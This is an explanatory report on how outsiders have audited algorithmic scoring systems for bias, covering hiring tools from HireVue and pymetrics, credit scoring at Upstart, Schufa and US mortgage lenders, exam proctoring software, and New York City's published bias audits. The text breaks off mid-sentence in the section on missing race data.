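The video interview company HireVue hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by the author Cathy O'Neil, to audit one of its products in April and May 2020. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. The software scored recorded answers and games on eight competencies, such as adaptability. In the case ORCAA considered, the highest-scoring candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-scoring were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest.

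ORCAA read HireVue's documents and interviewed its staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It asked each how the system could fail them, ranked the concerns, and agreed on remedies with HireVue. It did not analyze HireVue's data or test its models independently, according to *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, from the think tank Brookings. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that the company had not limited ORCAA's access, and that ORCAA had chosen to focus on how the algorithm affected people.

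This approach can reveal problems that a test of the code would miss. HireVue set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little speech, and analysis prompted by the audit showed that the rate differed by ethnicity. Very short answers such as "I don't know" were a major cause, and minority candidates gave more of them. HireVue responded by letting the algorithm score those answers, which closed the gap in how often it set videos aside. ORCAA's report doesn't include the scores those answers then received, so it is unclear whether the change helped the candidates.

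ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also said that this was not a comprehensive audit, that the case was not necessarily representative of HireVue's business, and that it had accepted the company's word on which remedies were in place. It considered accuracy only as agreement between the software's scores and those that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. The audit excluded the custom assessments that HireVue builds to predict a client's sales figures or performance reviews.

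In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted the audit's favorable conclusion. Several news outlets accused the company of mischaracterizing the audit. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of an AI monitoring company, told The Markup that turning ORCAA's analysis into marketing undermined "the legitimacy of the whole field". HireVue replied that it had made the report public and that its press release had specified the scenario. The release did mention early-career candidates, but it called the audited product "a representative use case" when ORCAA had said that it might not be, and it left out ORCAA's other caveats.

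HireVue (2020) also commissioned an audit from Landers, an industrial-organizational psychologist. HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really* (2022) reports that both HireVue audits relied on reviewing documents, interviewing people and trying the platform as a candidate would, whereas Wilson's team examined code.

### Terms that protect an auditor's independence

The three main agreements gave outsiders very different powers:

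| | Wilson and colleagues | Bommasani and colleagues | ORCAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Code, manuals, full data for one model | Scores and recommendations for all real applications over four years | Documents and interviews |
| Who chose the sample | Pymetrics, mostly at random | No sampling | HireVue, which ORCAA urged to pick a challenging case |
| Payment by the vendor | A grant to the university, before the findings | None in the published agreement | A commission |
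| Vendor's rights before publication | 30 days to fix problems, no veto | 30 days to remove confidential information, no veto | Not published |

Payment threatens an auditor's independence. Wilson and colleagues considered working for free, but worried that this would set a precedent that excluded auditors without another income and exploited graduate students. They decided that pymetrics should pay their university in full before it saw any results, so that it could not withhold money over a bad report. An auditor might still be lenient with a client in the hope of more work, so Brookings recommends that auditors have no other financial relationship with the company. HireVue announced that it and ORCAA would continue to collaborate.

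Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, as Wilson's team did. Pymetrics knew that the team would examine how the company trained and tested its models and might use fake data, but it didn't know which tests the team would run. However, the team let pymetrics choose the notebooks. If the team had drawn its own sample from a full list of projects, nobody would have had reason to suspect that the company had picked its best work.

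The right to publish matters most when the findings are bad. Wilson's team kept the final say over its report but agreed to keep quiet about any problem for 30 days so that pymetrics could fix it, a practice borrowed from computer security. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson has posted the contract, the budget and a promise not to work for pymetrics' competitors, so readers can judge the terms, which they cannot do for ORCAA.

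The auditors and the company were not completely separate. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the academic paper. According to the paper, they contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. The auditors wrote their final report alone, but at the company's request they removed the section on how pymetrics trains its models, so readers have to rely on the co-written paper for those details.

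The agreement that Bommasani and colleagues signed gave pymetrics no power to block their findings. Either side could end it with 30 days' notice, in which case the researchers would have lost access to the data but kept the right to publish. If they found a problem, pymetrics could start fixing it and have them describe its efforts in the paper. The researchers could not share the data and had to delete them when the agreement expired, so nobody else can check the results without a new agreement with the company.

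None of these terms would have prevented HireVue's misleading announcement. A contract could guard against such announcements by, for example, requiring the vendor to print the auditor's list of exclusions alongside any favorable quotation.

Even good terms apply only to vendors that agree to an audit, and those are probably the ones that expect to do well. O'Neil told The Markup that the most common reason she loses work is that lawyers fear an audit will find a problem the company can't fix, leaving it without "plausible deniability". Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will make vendors more reluctant to share data or even to ask applicants about race.

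## How have outsiders tested credit scoring?

The researchers who studied pymetrics had no data on job performance, whereas lenders keep records of repayment. US lenders must tell rejected applicants why they were rejected. US mortgage lenders also report the applications they receive to the federal government, which publishes most of the details.

The reasons a lender gives for refusing credit help only if they are accurate. The National Law Review describes a settlement in which Massachusetts regulators alleged that a student lender's refusal notices lacked accurate reasons and that the lender had never tested its AI underwriting models for discrimination.

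### The missing repayments

If a lender approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of them default, the default rate among borrowers is 5%, but nobody knows how many of the 300 rejected applicants would have repaid. The default rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 3.5%, if all 300 would have repaid, to 33.5%, if none would have.

The missing outcomes also distort comparisons between models, because an auditor can check a new model's predictions only on people the old model approved. Suppose the new model would reject 50 of the old model's borrowers, 40 of whom repaid, and replace them with 50 people the old model refused, 45 of whom would have repaid. The new model is better, but the auditor can see only the 40 good borrowers it would lose and the 10 defaults it would avoid.

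The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Lenders sometimes approve a low-scoring applicant because of something outside the score, such as large savings. Those borrowers may repay well, and an auditor who assumed that every refused applicant with the same score would also repay well would be too optimistic.

### One borrower, three colleges

Upstart is an online lending platform whose model uses education and work history as well as ordinary credit data. For *Educational Redlining* (2020), the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, used Upstart's public rate tool to request quotes for invented borrowers who differed only in the college they had attended. Each was a 24-year-old analyst in New York with a bachelor's degree, a $50,000 salary and $5,000 in savings, who wanted to refinance $30,000 of student debt over five years.

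| College | Annual rate | Origination fee | Total repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York University (NYU) | 16.34% | $1,231 | $42,288 |
| New Mexico State, which serves many Hispanic students | 19.23% | $1,862 | $44,011 |
| Howard, a historically Black university | 21.29% | $1,960 | $45,785 |

The Howard graduate would repay about $3,500 more than the NYU graduate. The fee comes out of the loan, so the Howard graduate would also have $729 less to put toward the old debt.

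Only the college differed, so the quotes are good evidence that it affected the price. They are weaker evidence that the college's racial makeup did, because NYU and Howard differ in many other ways. Comparing many colleges whose graduates earn similar amounts would have helped. The group says its other invented borrowers produced consistent results, but it gives Upstart figures for only three colleges. The quotes can't show whether graduates of one college default more often than those of another.

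The group's other case study, of Wells Fargo, is less convincing. It found that a community college student would pay $1,134 more on a $10,000 loan, but it compared the averages of two advertised interest rate ranges. The corresponding ranges of total cost overlapped heavily.

Upstart disputed the findings about its loans but soon changed its model. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) explains that the company stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and used graduates' average income instead. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group. If graduates of such a college earn 10% more than the average for those colleges, the model treats the college as 10% above the average for all colleges. The adjustment would help Howard but not New Mexico State, where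 no racial group reaches 80%.

### Inside Upstart's model

In December 2020, Upstart agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model. The agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), required the firm to test for adverse impact and to look for less discriminatory alternatives that kept the model's predictive power. The parties later disagreed about how much less accurate an alternative could be.

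The firm found no evidence that any single variable was useful mainly because it correlated with race, sex or age, which would make it a close proxy for that trait. But it could not rule out proxies that the model created by combining variables.

It did find that Black applicants were approved less often than white applicants. The impact ratio was below 0.90, the threshold the firm had chosen as a stricter version of the four-fifths rule. In National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, Upstart called such gaps "an industry-wide challenge" and attributed them to decades of racial inequities.

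The firm deliberately did not adjust the ratio for creditworthiness. Even a legitimate factor may have a less harmful substitute, and US law on disparate impact asks whether one exists. The gap therefore did not prove a violation, but it did require a search for a better model. Relman Colfax (2022) describes two candidates:

| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
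| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at 0.90 or above |
| Loans that applicants accept | Up 3.7% | Up 10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | Down about 3.6% | Down about 12.2% |

The error measure is confidential and reflects both defaults and early repayments. The firm would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished.

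### How much accuracy can a lender give up?

Upstart and the monitor agreed that Model 2 had a larger measured error, but not on whether the difference mattered. Here is a simplified example, with invented errors for five batches of past loans:

| Batch | Current model | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 76 | 4 |
| 2 | 86 | 91 | 5 |
| 3 | 100 | 105 | 5 |
| 4 | 114 | 119 | 5 |
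| 5 | 128 | 133 | 5 |
| Average | 100 | 104.8 | 4.8 |

Upstart compares the models batch by batch and would reject the alternative because it does worse every time. Relman Colfax looks at how much the current model's average might vary. The standard error here is about 10 points, so Relman Colfax would treat anything up to 110 as within the current model's normal range and accept the alternative.

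Upstart's method is better for finding out which model is more accurate. Comparing the models within each batch removes variation that affects both, as pairing job applications does. The monitor's range also depends on the number of batches. It was 10 points with 5 batches but would have been about 5 points with 15 batches, in which case Model 2 would only just have passed.

A consistent difference can still be too small to matter, which was the monitor's main point. Model 2 predicted defaults as well as Upstart's model did. In a separate experiment, another alternative model was 8.9 points worse than a baseline model on loans from the period used to build them, but only 0.4 points worse on later loans. The firm had used some of those later loans to choose the alternative's variables, so they were not a fully independent test.

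The best evidence for Upstart may be the 3.6% fall in expected profit, which its investors could well notice. But the calculation assumes the current model's predictions are correct, which puts any model that makes different predictions at a disadvantage. It also leaves out refused applicants who would have repaid, and there may be quite a few of them, since the monitor found signs that Upstart's model overpredicted defaults.

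Upstart adopted nearly all of the other recommendations from Relman Colfax, the monitor. According to a joint statement on its website, Upstart believed the monitor's alternative model would reduce accuracy unacceptably. The company proposed its own method for finding fairer models, but the monitor did not validate it. Relman Colfax warned that if an alternative has to match the current model exactly, lenders will rarely adopt one, and even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing".

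### Donated credit reports

Upstart let the monitor see its data, but Schufa, Germany's biggest credit agency, kept its formula secret, so two campaign groups collected its scores from the people it had scored. According to Köppen (2020), in *Why Algorithmic Accountability Reporting Is So Important*, Schufa's scores affect 67 million consumers. They may need a good score to rent an apartment, get a loan or pay online.

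The Open Knowledge Foundation (2018) and AlgorithmWatch asked people to request their own Schufa credit reports and upload them. People made more than 30,000 requests and uploaded about 3,000 reports. Data journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk and Der Spiegel analyzed roughly 2,000 of these and warned that the sample was not representative.

The warning matters because people with surprising scores had more reason to take part. Suppose 10% of the 30,000 had an unexpectedly bad score, and 30% of them donated, compared with 8% of everyone else. Unexpectedly bad scores would then make up 29% of the donations, nearly three times their share of the 30,000.

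The journalists found people with poor scores and no record of missed payments. The Open Knowledge Foundation concluded that the scoring procedure was broken, but this doesn't follow. A score is a prediction, and people with short credit histories may default more often even if they have never missed a payment. Checking this would require later repayment records, which the donors did not supply. Without those records, the finding that younger men scored worse than older men doesn't show that the procedure was broken either.

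More worryingly, Schufa had stored at most three pieces of business information on almost a quarter of the people in the sample, yet it gave scores to two decimal places, such as 97.41%.

The strongest finding came from comparing versions of the score for the same person. AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box* reports that versions 2 and 3 differed by up to 10% in one case. Self-selection can't explain a difference within one person's report, though it could make such differences look more common than they are. Schufa said newer versions were more accurate, but some of its clients apparently still used the older one, so a person's score could depend on which version a bank had bought.

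Schufa sent the journalists extensive answers but forbade them to quote or even summarize them. After the EU's new data protection law took effect in May 2018, Schufa gave people much less information, and the campaign's organizers could no longer use new data donations.

Schufa has since become more open. In March 2026 it replaced about 250 data points with 12 published criteria, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*. Outsiders no longer have to guess what goes into the score, but they still need repayment data to test whether it predicts repayment. The consumer federation vzbv (2026) has collected complaints from people whose ratings fell although their finances had not changed. These complaints show that the switch affected some people, but not how many, since people whose scores rose have little reason to complain.

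### Mortgage data without credit scores

Outsiders can study US mortgages without donated data. *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (Martinez, 2021) describes The Markup's analysis of 2.4 million applications for ordinary home loans from 2019. The team compared applicants who were similar on paper, using a regression with 17 variables, including race, income, loan size and debt-to-income ratio.

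The Markup reported that lenders were 1.8 times as likely to refuse Black applicants, and 1.4 times as likely to refuse Latino applicants, as similar white ones. These are odds ratios, which slightly overstate the difference in probability. If lenders refuse 10% of white applicants, the odds of refusal are 10 to 90. Multiplying those odds by 1.8 gives a refusal rate of 16.7% for similar Black applicants, which is about 1.7 times as high.

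Banking trade groups objected that the analysis left out credit scores and credit histories. The analysis could not include them because the government, which receives the scores from lenders, withholds them to protect applicants' privacy. The Markup pointed out, in a version of the story republished by News 12, that several large trade groups had opposed even collecting the variables they now called vital.

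Some evidence still supports the objection. Lenders cited credit history in 33% of refusals of Black applicants and 21% of refusals of white applicants. Among applicants for the most standard loans, the median credit score was 35 points higher for white applicants than for Black applicants.

The Markup also named seven lenders that were at least twice as likely to refuse Black or Latino applicants. All seven said they followed the law. Fairway Independent Mortgage said its own analysis, which included credit characteristics, found no significant racial gap. Outsiders can't check that claim with the public data.

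### The same gap with credit scores

As with pooled jobs, combining applicants with strong and weak credit histories can inflate a gap:

| Credit history | White applicants refused | Black applicants refused | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40 of 800 (5%) | 35 of 500 (7%) | 2 points |
| Weak | 50 of 200 (25%) | 135 of 500 (27%) | 2 points |
| All applicants | 90 of 1,000 (9%) | 170 of 1,000 (17%) | 8 points |

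An auditor without access to applicants' credit histories would see only the 8-point gap, most of which exists because a larger share of Black applicants have weak histories.

Federal Reserve economists found a similar pattern in confidential government records, which include credit scores. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) report that lenders refused about 18% of Black applicants in 2018 and 2019, more than twice the rate for white applicants. The gap shrank to 2 percentage points after they accounted for credit scores, other risk factors and the recommendations of automated underwriting systems that do not consider race. Earlier studies they cite, which lacked credit scores, found gaps of 7 to 10 percentage points.

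Even the 2-point gap may not be entirely due to discrimination. It was larger at lenders that were also stricter with white applicants, and close to zero at the least strict lenders. Bhutta and colleagues infer that lenders were reacting to something missing from the data, such as savings. That is plausible, but strict lenders also turn away more borderline applicants, and prejudice might matter most in those cases.

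A gap that is small in percentage points can be large in relative terms. In *The Role of Race in Mortgage Application Denials*, Ky and Lim (2022) studied 6.1 million applications for standard 30-year loans. Lenders refused 7.4% of applications from Black applicants and 3.0% of those from white applicants. After controlling for credit scores, Ky and Lim still found a gap of 2.9 points, almost as large as the white refusal rate, so a Black applicant was about twice as likely to be refused as a similar white applicant. The Markup found a ratio no higher than that, though in a different sample. In the broader set of loans that Bhutta and colleagues studied, a gap of 2 points is only about a quarter of the white refusal rate.

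The five tests differed in what they could hold constant:

| Test | What it held constant | What it could not account for |
|---|---|---|
| Student Borrower Protection Center | Everything entered except the college | Whether graduates of different colleges repay equally well |
| Relman Colfax | Nothing, when measuring approval gaps | How refused applicants would have repaid |
| Open Knowledge Foundation and its partners | The person, when comparing score versions | Who chose to donate; later repayment |
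| Martinez | Income, debt, loan size and other public details | Credit scores and histories |
| Bhutta and colleagues | Credit scores and automated recommendations as well | Savings and other unrecorded risks |

Adding controls can change the question a test answers, so it does not always make the test better. Bhutta and colleagues asked whether lenders treat people with the same recorded risks differently because of race, so they had to control for credit scores. Relman Colfax was looking for a model that could approve more Black applicants and still meet the lender's business needs, and controlling for the factors the existing model used could have hidden the gap it was looking for. Neither approach tests whether the credit score is equally accurate for everyone. If a score underrates reliable Black borrowers, a lender that treats equal scores equally will still refuse too many of them,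 and a regression that controls for the score will show no gap.

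## How have outsiders tested exam proctoring software?

Universities rarely find out which students cheated, so researchers at one Dutch university paid students to sit an exam and asked some of them to cheat. Most other outsiders have compared how the software treats different groups of students.

### From a webcam to a suspicion score

Proctoring software records students through their webcam and microphone while they take an exam at home. A face-detection model checks whether a face is in view. Some products also use face recognition, which compares the face with a stored photograph to check that the right person is taking the exam. The software adds a flag when, for example, the face disappears, a second person appears or the internet connection drops.

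The product then combines the flags into a score. Respondus Monitor gives each recording a low, medium or high "priority" and puts the high ones at the top of the instructor's list. Proctorio calculates a suspicion level from 0 to 100, according to *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021). The instructor decides how much weight to give each kind of behavior, such as head and eye movement. The software also counts "abnormalities", which depend on how far a student differs from the rest of the group. By default, a level up to 35 is low and 60 or more is high. Instructors can change the settings after the exam, so the same recording can later be rated more or less suspicious.

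Staff are supposed to make the final decision about fraud. According to Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Online Proctoring*, reviewers at one Dutch institution report possible fraud to an examination board, which investigates and reaches a verdict.

Comparing students with the group average disadvantages those who move differently. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025) notes that these products commonly flag people who look away or make unusual movements, including neurodivergent students who stim (make repetitive movements, often to stay calm). It also cites a student whom the software ejected from a test for using a zoom function that was part of an approved accommodation. These examples come from earlier research and journalism, and don't show how often this happens.

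### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 1,000 students take an exam and 20 of them, or 2%, cheat. Software that catches 80% of cheaters and wrongly flags 5% of honest students will flag 16 cheaters and 49 honest students. Only 16 of the 65 flags, about one in four, are right. In general, the share of flags that are right is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of students who cheat, s is the share of cheaters the software catches, and f is the share of honest students it wrongly flags. A careful reviewer can clear the 49 honest students, but one who assumes that the software is usually right may not.

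The answer depends heavily on p, which nobody knows. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites a review of surveys in which 29.9% of students admitted cheating in online exams before the pandemic and 54.7% during it. If 30% of students cheated in a given exam, the same software would be right about 87% of the time. But the rate for a single exam is probably lower than the surveys suggest, because a student who has cheated at some point may not have cheated in most exams. The paper also cites a study of 18 courses in which students' scores in unproctored online exams correlated at 0.59 with their supervised in-person performance. The study's researchers concluded that cheating was either uncommon or didn't help much.

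### Flags at the University of Louisville

Instructors are well placed to look for differences between groups because they can see the flags for all their students. In *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software*, Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues (2022) examined Respondus Monitor's reports on 357 students, using one exam from each of four large science and technology courses at the University of Louisville in the fall of 2020.

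The researchers classified skin tone from the photograph each student took before the exam. Two raters chose the same one of six categories only 47% of the time but were within one category of each other 97.5% of the time, so the team merged the six categories into three.

| Average per student | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium (187) | Lighter (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
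| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of the exam flagged | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |
| Share of the exam with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

Students with darker skin received about five times as many flags as those with lighter skin. "Missing from frame" flags account for about four fifths of that gap, which suggests that the main problem was face detection. Students with darker skin were also significantly more likely to receive a medium or high priority score, although 82% of all students were rated low priority. The software flagged Black students for an average of 2.80 minutes and white students for 0.85 minutes.

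Men and women received similar numbers of flags overall. The software flagged women with darker skin 5.6 times as often as women with lighter skin, and the paper concludes that women with darker skin also fared much worse than men with darker skin. The evidence for that last comparison is weak, because the sample included only 24 women and 17 men with darker skin. The software detected their faces for similar shares of the exam, 78% for the women and 81% for the men.

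More cheating by students with darker skin does not appear to explain the gap. The team watched the 298 recordings still available and found possible cheating in 12. Ten of those students had medium skin tones, so at most two had darker skin, and none were Black. Twelve cases are too few to rule out a modest difference in cheating, but they don't support a fivefold one. The software had rated eight of the 12 as low priority, so an instructor who skipped low-priority recordings would have missed most of the suspected cheaters.

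The team also found no significant group differences in noise or in whether students left the frame, though it did not count how often each student left. Students with darker or medium skin were slightly more likely to be lit from behind or from the side. That may explain part of the gap, but an honest student flagged because of lighting has still been wrongly flagged.

Unequal error rates make the base-rate problem worse for some groups of students than for others. If the software in the earlier example wrongly flagged 15% of honest students in one group instead of 5%, only about one in ten of that group's flags would be correct.

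Yoder-Himes and colleagues did not find out whether instructors accused any students because of a flag. A university report found that the software was never the main evidence in a reported case and supported the accusation in only three. But instructors told the team that they often relied on the software informally.

### Testing the face models on photographs

Respondus Monitor's reports could not show how well its face detection would work on other people. Outsiders can test this directly if they can identify the model a product uses and get a copy of it.

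Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022), in *Watching the watchers*, tested Examplify, which 55% of the top 180 US law schools used. Examplify compares each student's face with a stored photograph before the exam and can repeat the check during the exam. The researchers found that Examplify used face-api.js, a free model that anyone can download. They ran the model on four collections of photographs and measured how often it failed to match two pictures of the same person.

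The average failure rate was 11.47%, but this is a simple average of four results that ranged from 0.66% to 22%. The table shows the three collections that the team broke down by race.

| Photographs | Everyone | Black | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORPH-II (government photographs) | 0.66% | 0.57% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| LFWA+ (uncontrolled conditions) | 22% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| VGGFace2 (image search results) | 14% | 20% | 13% | 14% |

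The model did worse on Black faces than on white ones in VGGFace2 but slightly better in MORPH-II, so an auditor who used only one dataset could have reported either result. Students' webcam pictures probably fall between government photographs and random internet pictures, so the failure rate in real exams is uncertain. Even a low rate matters if the software repeats the check. At a 1% failure rate, ten independent checks would fail an honest student at least once in about one exam out of ten.

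Lucy Satheesan, a student and software researcher, tested Proctorio's face detection in 2021. According to Motherboard's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces*, Satheesan found that files in Proctorio's browser extension had the same names as models from OpenCV, a free software library, and that the two gave identical results on the same faces. A security researcher reproduced the analysis. Satheesan then ran the models on nearly 11,000 faces from FairFace, a collection with labels for race:

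| Label | No face detected |
|---|---|
| Black | 57% |
| Middle Eastern | 41% |
| White | 40% |
| East Asian | 37% |
| Southeast Asian or Indian | 35% |
| Latino | 33% |

Proctorio's *Setting the Record Straight* objects that FairFace contains children, cartoons, side views and people hiding their faces, but no webcam pictures. This is a good reason to doubt that the software misses 40% of white students in real exams. It is a weaker explanation for the 17-point gap between Black and white faces, because the unsuitable pictures would have to be more common among the pictures of Black people. The gap could still be much smaller on easier pictures. Webcam pictures of adults at their desks would be a better test.

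Proctorio also says outside auditors have examined its software since 2019 and "found no measurable bias". It offers their reports to current and prospective customers, a group that excludes most students and researchers.

### Asking students to cheat

None of these tests could measure how many cheaters the software catches, because nobody knew for certain who had cheated. Bergmans and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding in advance who would cheat. They recruited 30 computer science students at the University of Twente to take a specially written exam under Proctorio, and told six to cheat, five to act nervously, and 19 to behave normally.

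Proctorio flagged none of the students, including the six who cheated. With the default settings, no student's suspicion level rose above 51. Staff who reviewed the recordings without knowing who had cheated caught one cheater and wrongly suspected one honest student. They had seen Proctorio's results and mostly watched the moments it had marked, because they found the full recordings too boring to concentrate on.

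The scores also did not reliably rank cheaters above everyone else, which could have made even low scores useful. Another Dutch university recommended that staff always review the highest-scoring 20%, but only one of the six cheaters ranked that high, about what chance would produce. The team then used its knowledge of who had cheated to adjust the settings to try to expose each cheater, but three still never reached the top 20%.

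Six cheaters are too few to support the paper's conclusion that the software's ability to detect cheating is "very close to zero". If the true detection rate were 46%, the software would still miss all six about one time in 40, so the 95% confidence interval runs from zero to about 46%. A rate of 80% is much less compatible with the result, because the software would then miss all six only about one time in 16,000. The software flagged none of the 24 honest students, which is compatible with a true false-flag rate of up to 14%.

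These figures apply only to the kind of cheating the students tried. The students knew more about computers than most, could plan together, and were told to focus on technical methods. They also had nothing at stake, so they may have looked calmer than real cheaters. Proctorio's spokesperson pointed Motherboard to three studies with larger and more varied samples, but none was a controlled experiment.

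Software that catches few cheaters may still deter people from trying, and most of the Twente students expected it to. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* describes a separate study of 648 students, in which average scores in two online courses were 10 to 20 percentage points lower with webcam proctoring than in earlier, unproctored terms. Less cheating is a plausible reason, and anxiety could be another. Bergmans and colleagues cite researchers who attributed a smaller difference of 3% to anxiety.

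### Robin Pocornie's complaint

Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, took exams under Proctorio in 2020–21. The software sometimes displayed "face not found" or "room too dark", and she had to log in again during exams. NL Times' *Webcam exam software “discriminatory,” doesn’t recognize darker skin tones, says student* reports that the software recognized her only after she pointed an extra light at her face. She complained to the university, which denied that her skin color was the cause, and then to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which gives non-binding rulings on discrimination.

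Pocornie knew what had happened to her but couldn't inspect the software to find out why, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights did not require her to. Its *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) explains that European case law lets someone in her position rely on more general evidence. Research showed that face detection tends to work less well on dark skin, and both sides agreed that the software had caused her problems. Together, these facts created a presumption of discrimination, which moved the burden of proof to the university.

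VU had not yet met that burden. The audit that Proctorio cited was not public, and the university's own data did not adequately compare Pocornie with other students. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti cheating software could be racist says human rights institute* (2022) notes that VU had not supplied other students' average log-in times. The Institute gave VU ten weeks to provide better evidence.

The university responded with a statistical report by one of its own professors. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom analyzed the report for Pocornie's supporters and argued that it did not show the software was free of discrimination. But the Institute chose to examine only her case, not the software in general, according to Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023).

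In October 2023 the Institute ruled that VU had not discriminated by using Proctorio. Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023) quotes the Institute's finding that Pocornie had no more problems than other students and that hers came from things like a poor internet connection or her glasses. The Institute added that the software might still discriminate in other situations.

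One student's log-ins are weak evidence about the software either way. Proctorio says in its *Response to RTL Nieuws* that Pocornie got into all 15 of her exams within a minute, except for one two-minute delay caused by her glasses. If the face check failed 5% of the time for most students and 10% of the time for those with dark skin, a student with dark skin would still have a 55% chance of at most one failed check in 15 exams. Normal log-in times would also be misleading if Pocornie got them by shining a lamp in her face.

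The Institute did not blame VU for failing to test the software beforehand, because the university had been under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on Proctorio's information. But it found that VU had discriminated in handling the complaint, which the university left for seven months, according to Ad Valvas' *‘VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint’*. VU apologized and said it would reconsider remote exams. Proctorio's chief executive, Olsen, announced in *Our Commitment to Our Principles* that the company was ending its contract with VU because of how the university had treated the complaint.

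## What can regulators, courts and scored people obtain?

Robin Pocornie's complaint led her university to submit a statistical report on its proctoring software. She could not have produced this report herself. Other laws make vendors or their customers hand over information about scoring systems, but they differ in who may request it and who may see it.

| Route | Who can demand information | What they can get | Who sees it |
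|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory published audit | A city or state, from employers | Selection rates and impact ratios | Anyone |
| Inspection | A regulator | Documents and data, sometimes source code | The regulator, and the public in summary at most |
| Lawsuit | Each side, under a court's supervision | Records relevant to the claims | Mostly the two sides and their experts |
| Individual rights | The person scored | Their own data and an explanation | That person, who may share it |

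### The ratios New York employers must publish

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). Since July 2023 the city has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The law places no duties on the vendor, although the vendor may arrange an audit for its customers.

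The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. If a tool selects who advances, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it gives scores, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the whole sample's median. The auditor then uses these rates to calculate impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not for age or disability.

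The rule includes made-up results for a tool that scores 168 applicants on "culture fit". These are some of the combined groups:

| Group | Applicants | Scored above the median | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic men | 16 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men | 4 | 75% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 12 | 50% | 0.67 |
| White men | 20 | 35% | 0.47 |
| Asian women | 12 | 25% | 0.33 |

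An employer that published these figures could keep using the tool, because Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, confirms that the law doesn't require them to act on the results, though they must still obey other laws against discrimination. The law also doesn't require the auditor to check whether "culture fit" predicts anything.

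One person in a small group can change every ratio. If all four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men had scored above the median, their rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for White men would have dropped from 0.47 to about 0.35. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but those four men make up 2.4%.

Using the median is a bigger problem, since many employers interview far fewer than half of their applicants. Suppose 100 White and 100 Black people apply, and 52 of the White applicants and 48 of the Black applicants score above the median. The published ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 are White and 6 are Black, the ratio of interview rates is 0.43.

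The rules also leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. An auditor with a spreadsheet of past results could do all the required calculations without running the software.

### What the published audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, after hundreds of hours of searching because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers had erased earlier results by posting a new audit at the same web address.

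DCWP lets an employer base its audit on data pooled from many employers if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. The pooled data can cover different kinds of jobs. Pooling can hide adverse impact in individual positions, as it did at pymetrics, and can make the audit almost irrelevant to the employer relying on it. A company that supplied 200 of 100,000 records could have rejected every Black applicant without noticeably changing the ratio on its website.

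Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the company that posted the audit. Gerchick and colleagues also found that audits of HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably contained the same underlying results.

About 16% of the reports used test data, which the city allows when there are too few real records. DCWP sets no standards for such data, and some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. In a large sample, random scores give every group a ratio close to 1, however biased the real tool is.

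Missing information affected many more audits. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and DCWP forbids auditors to guess it. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and another *x* applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate lies between

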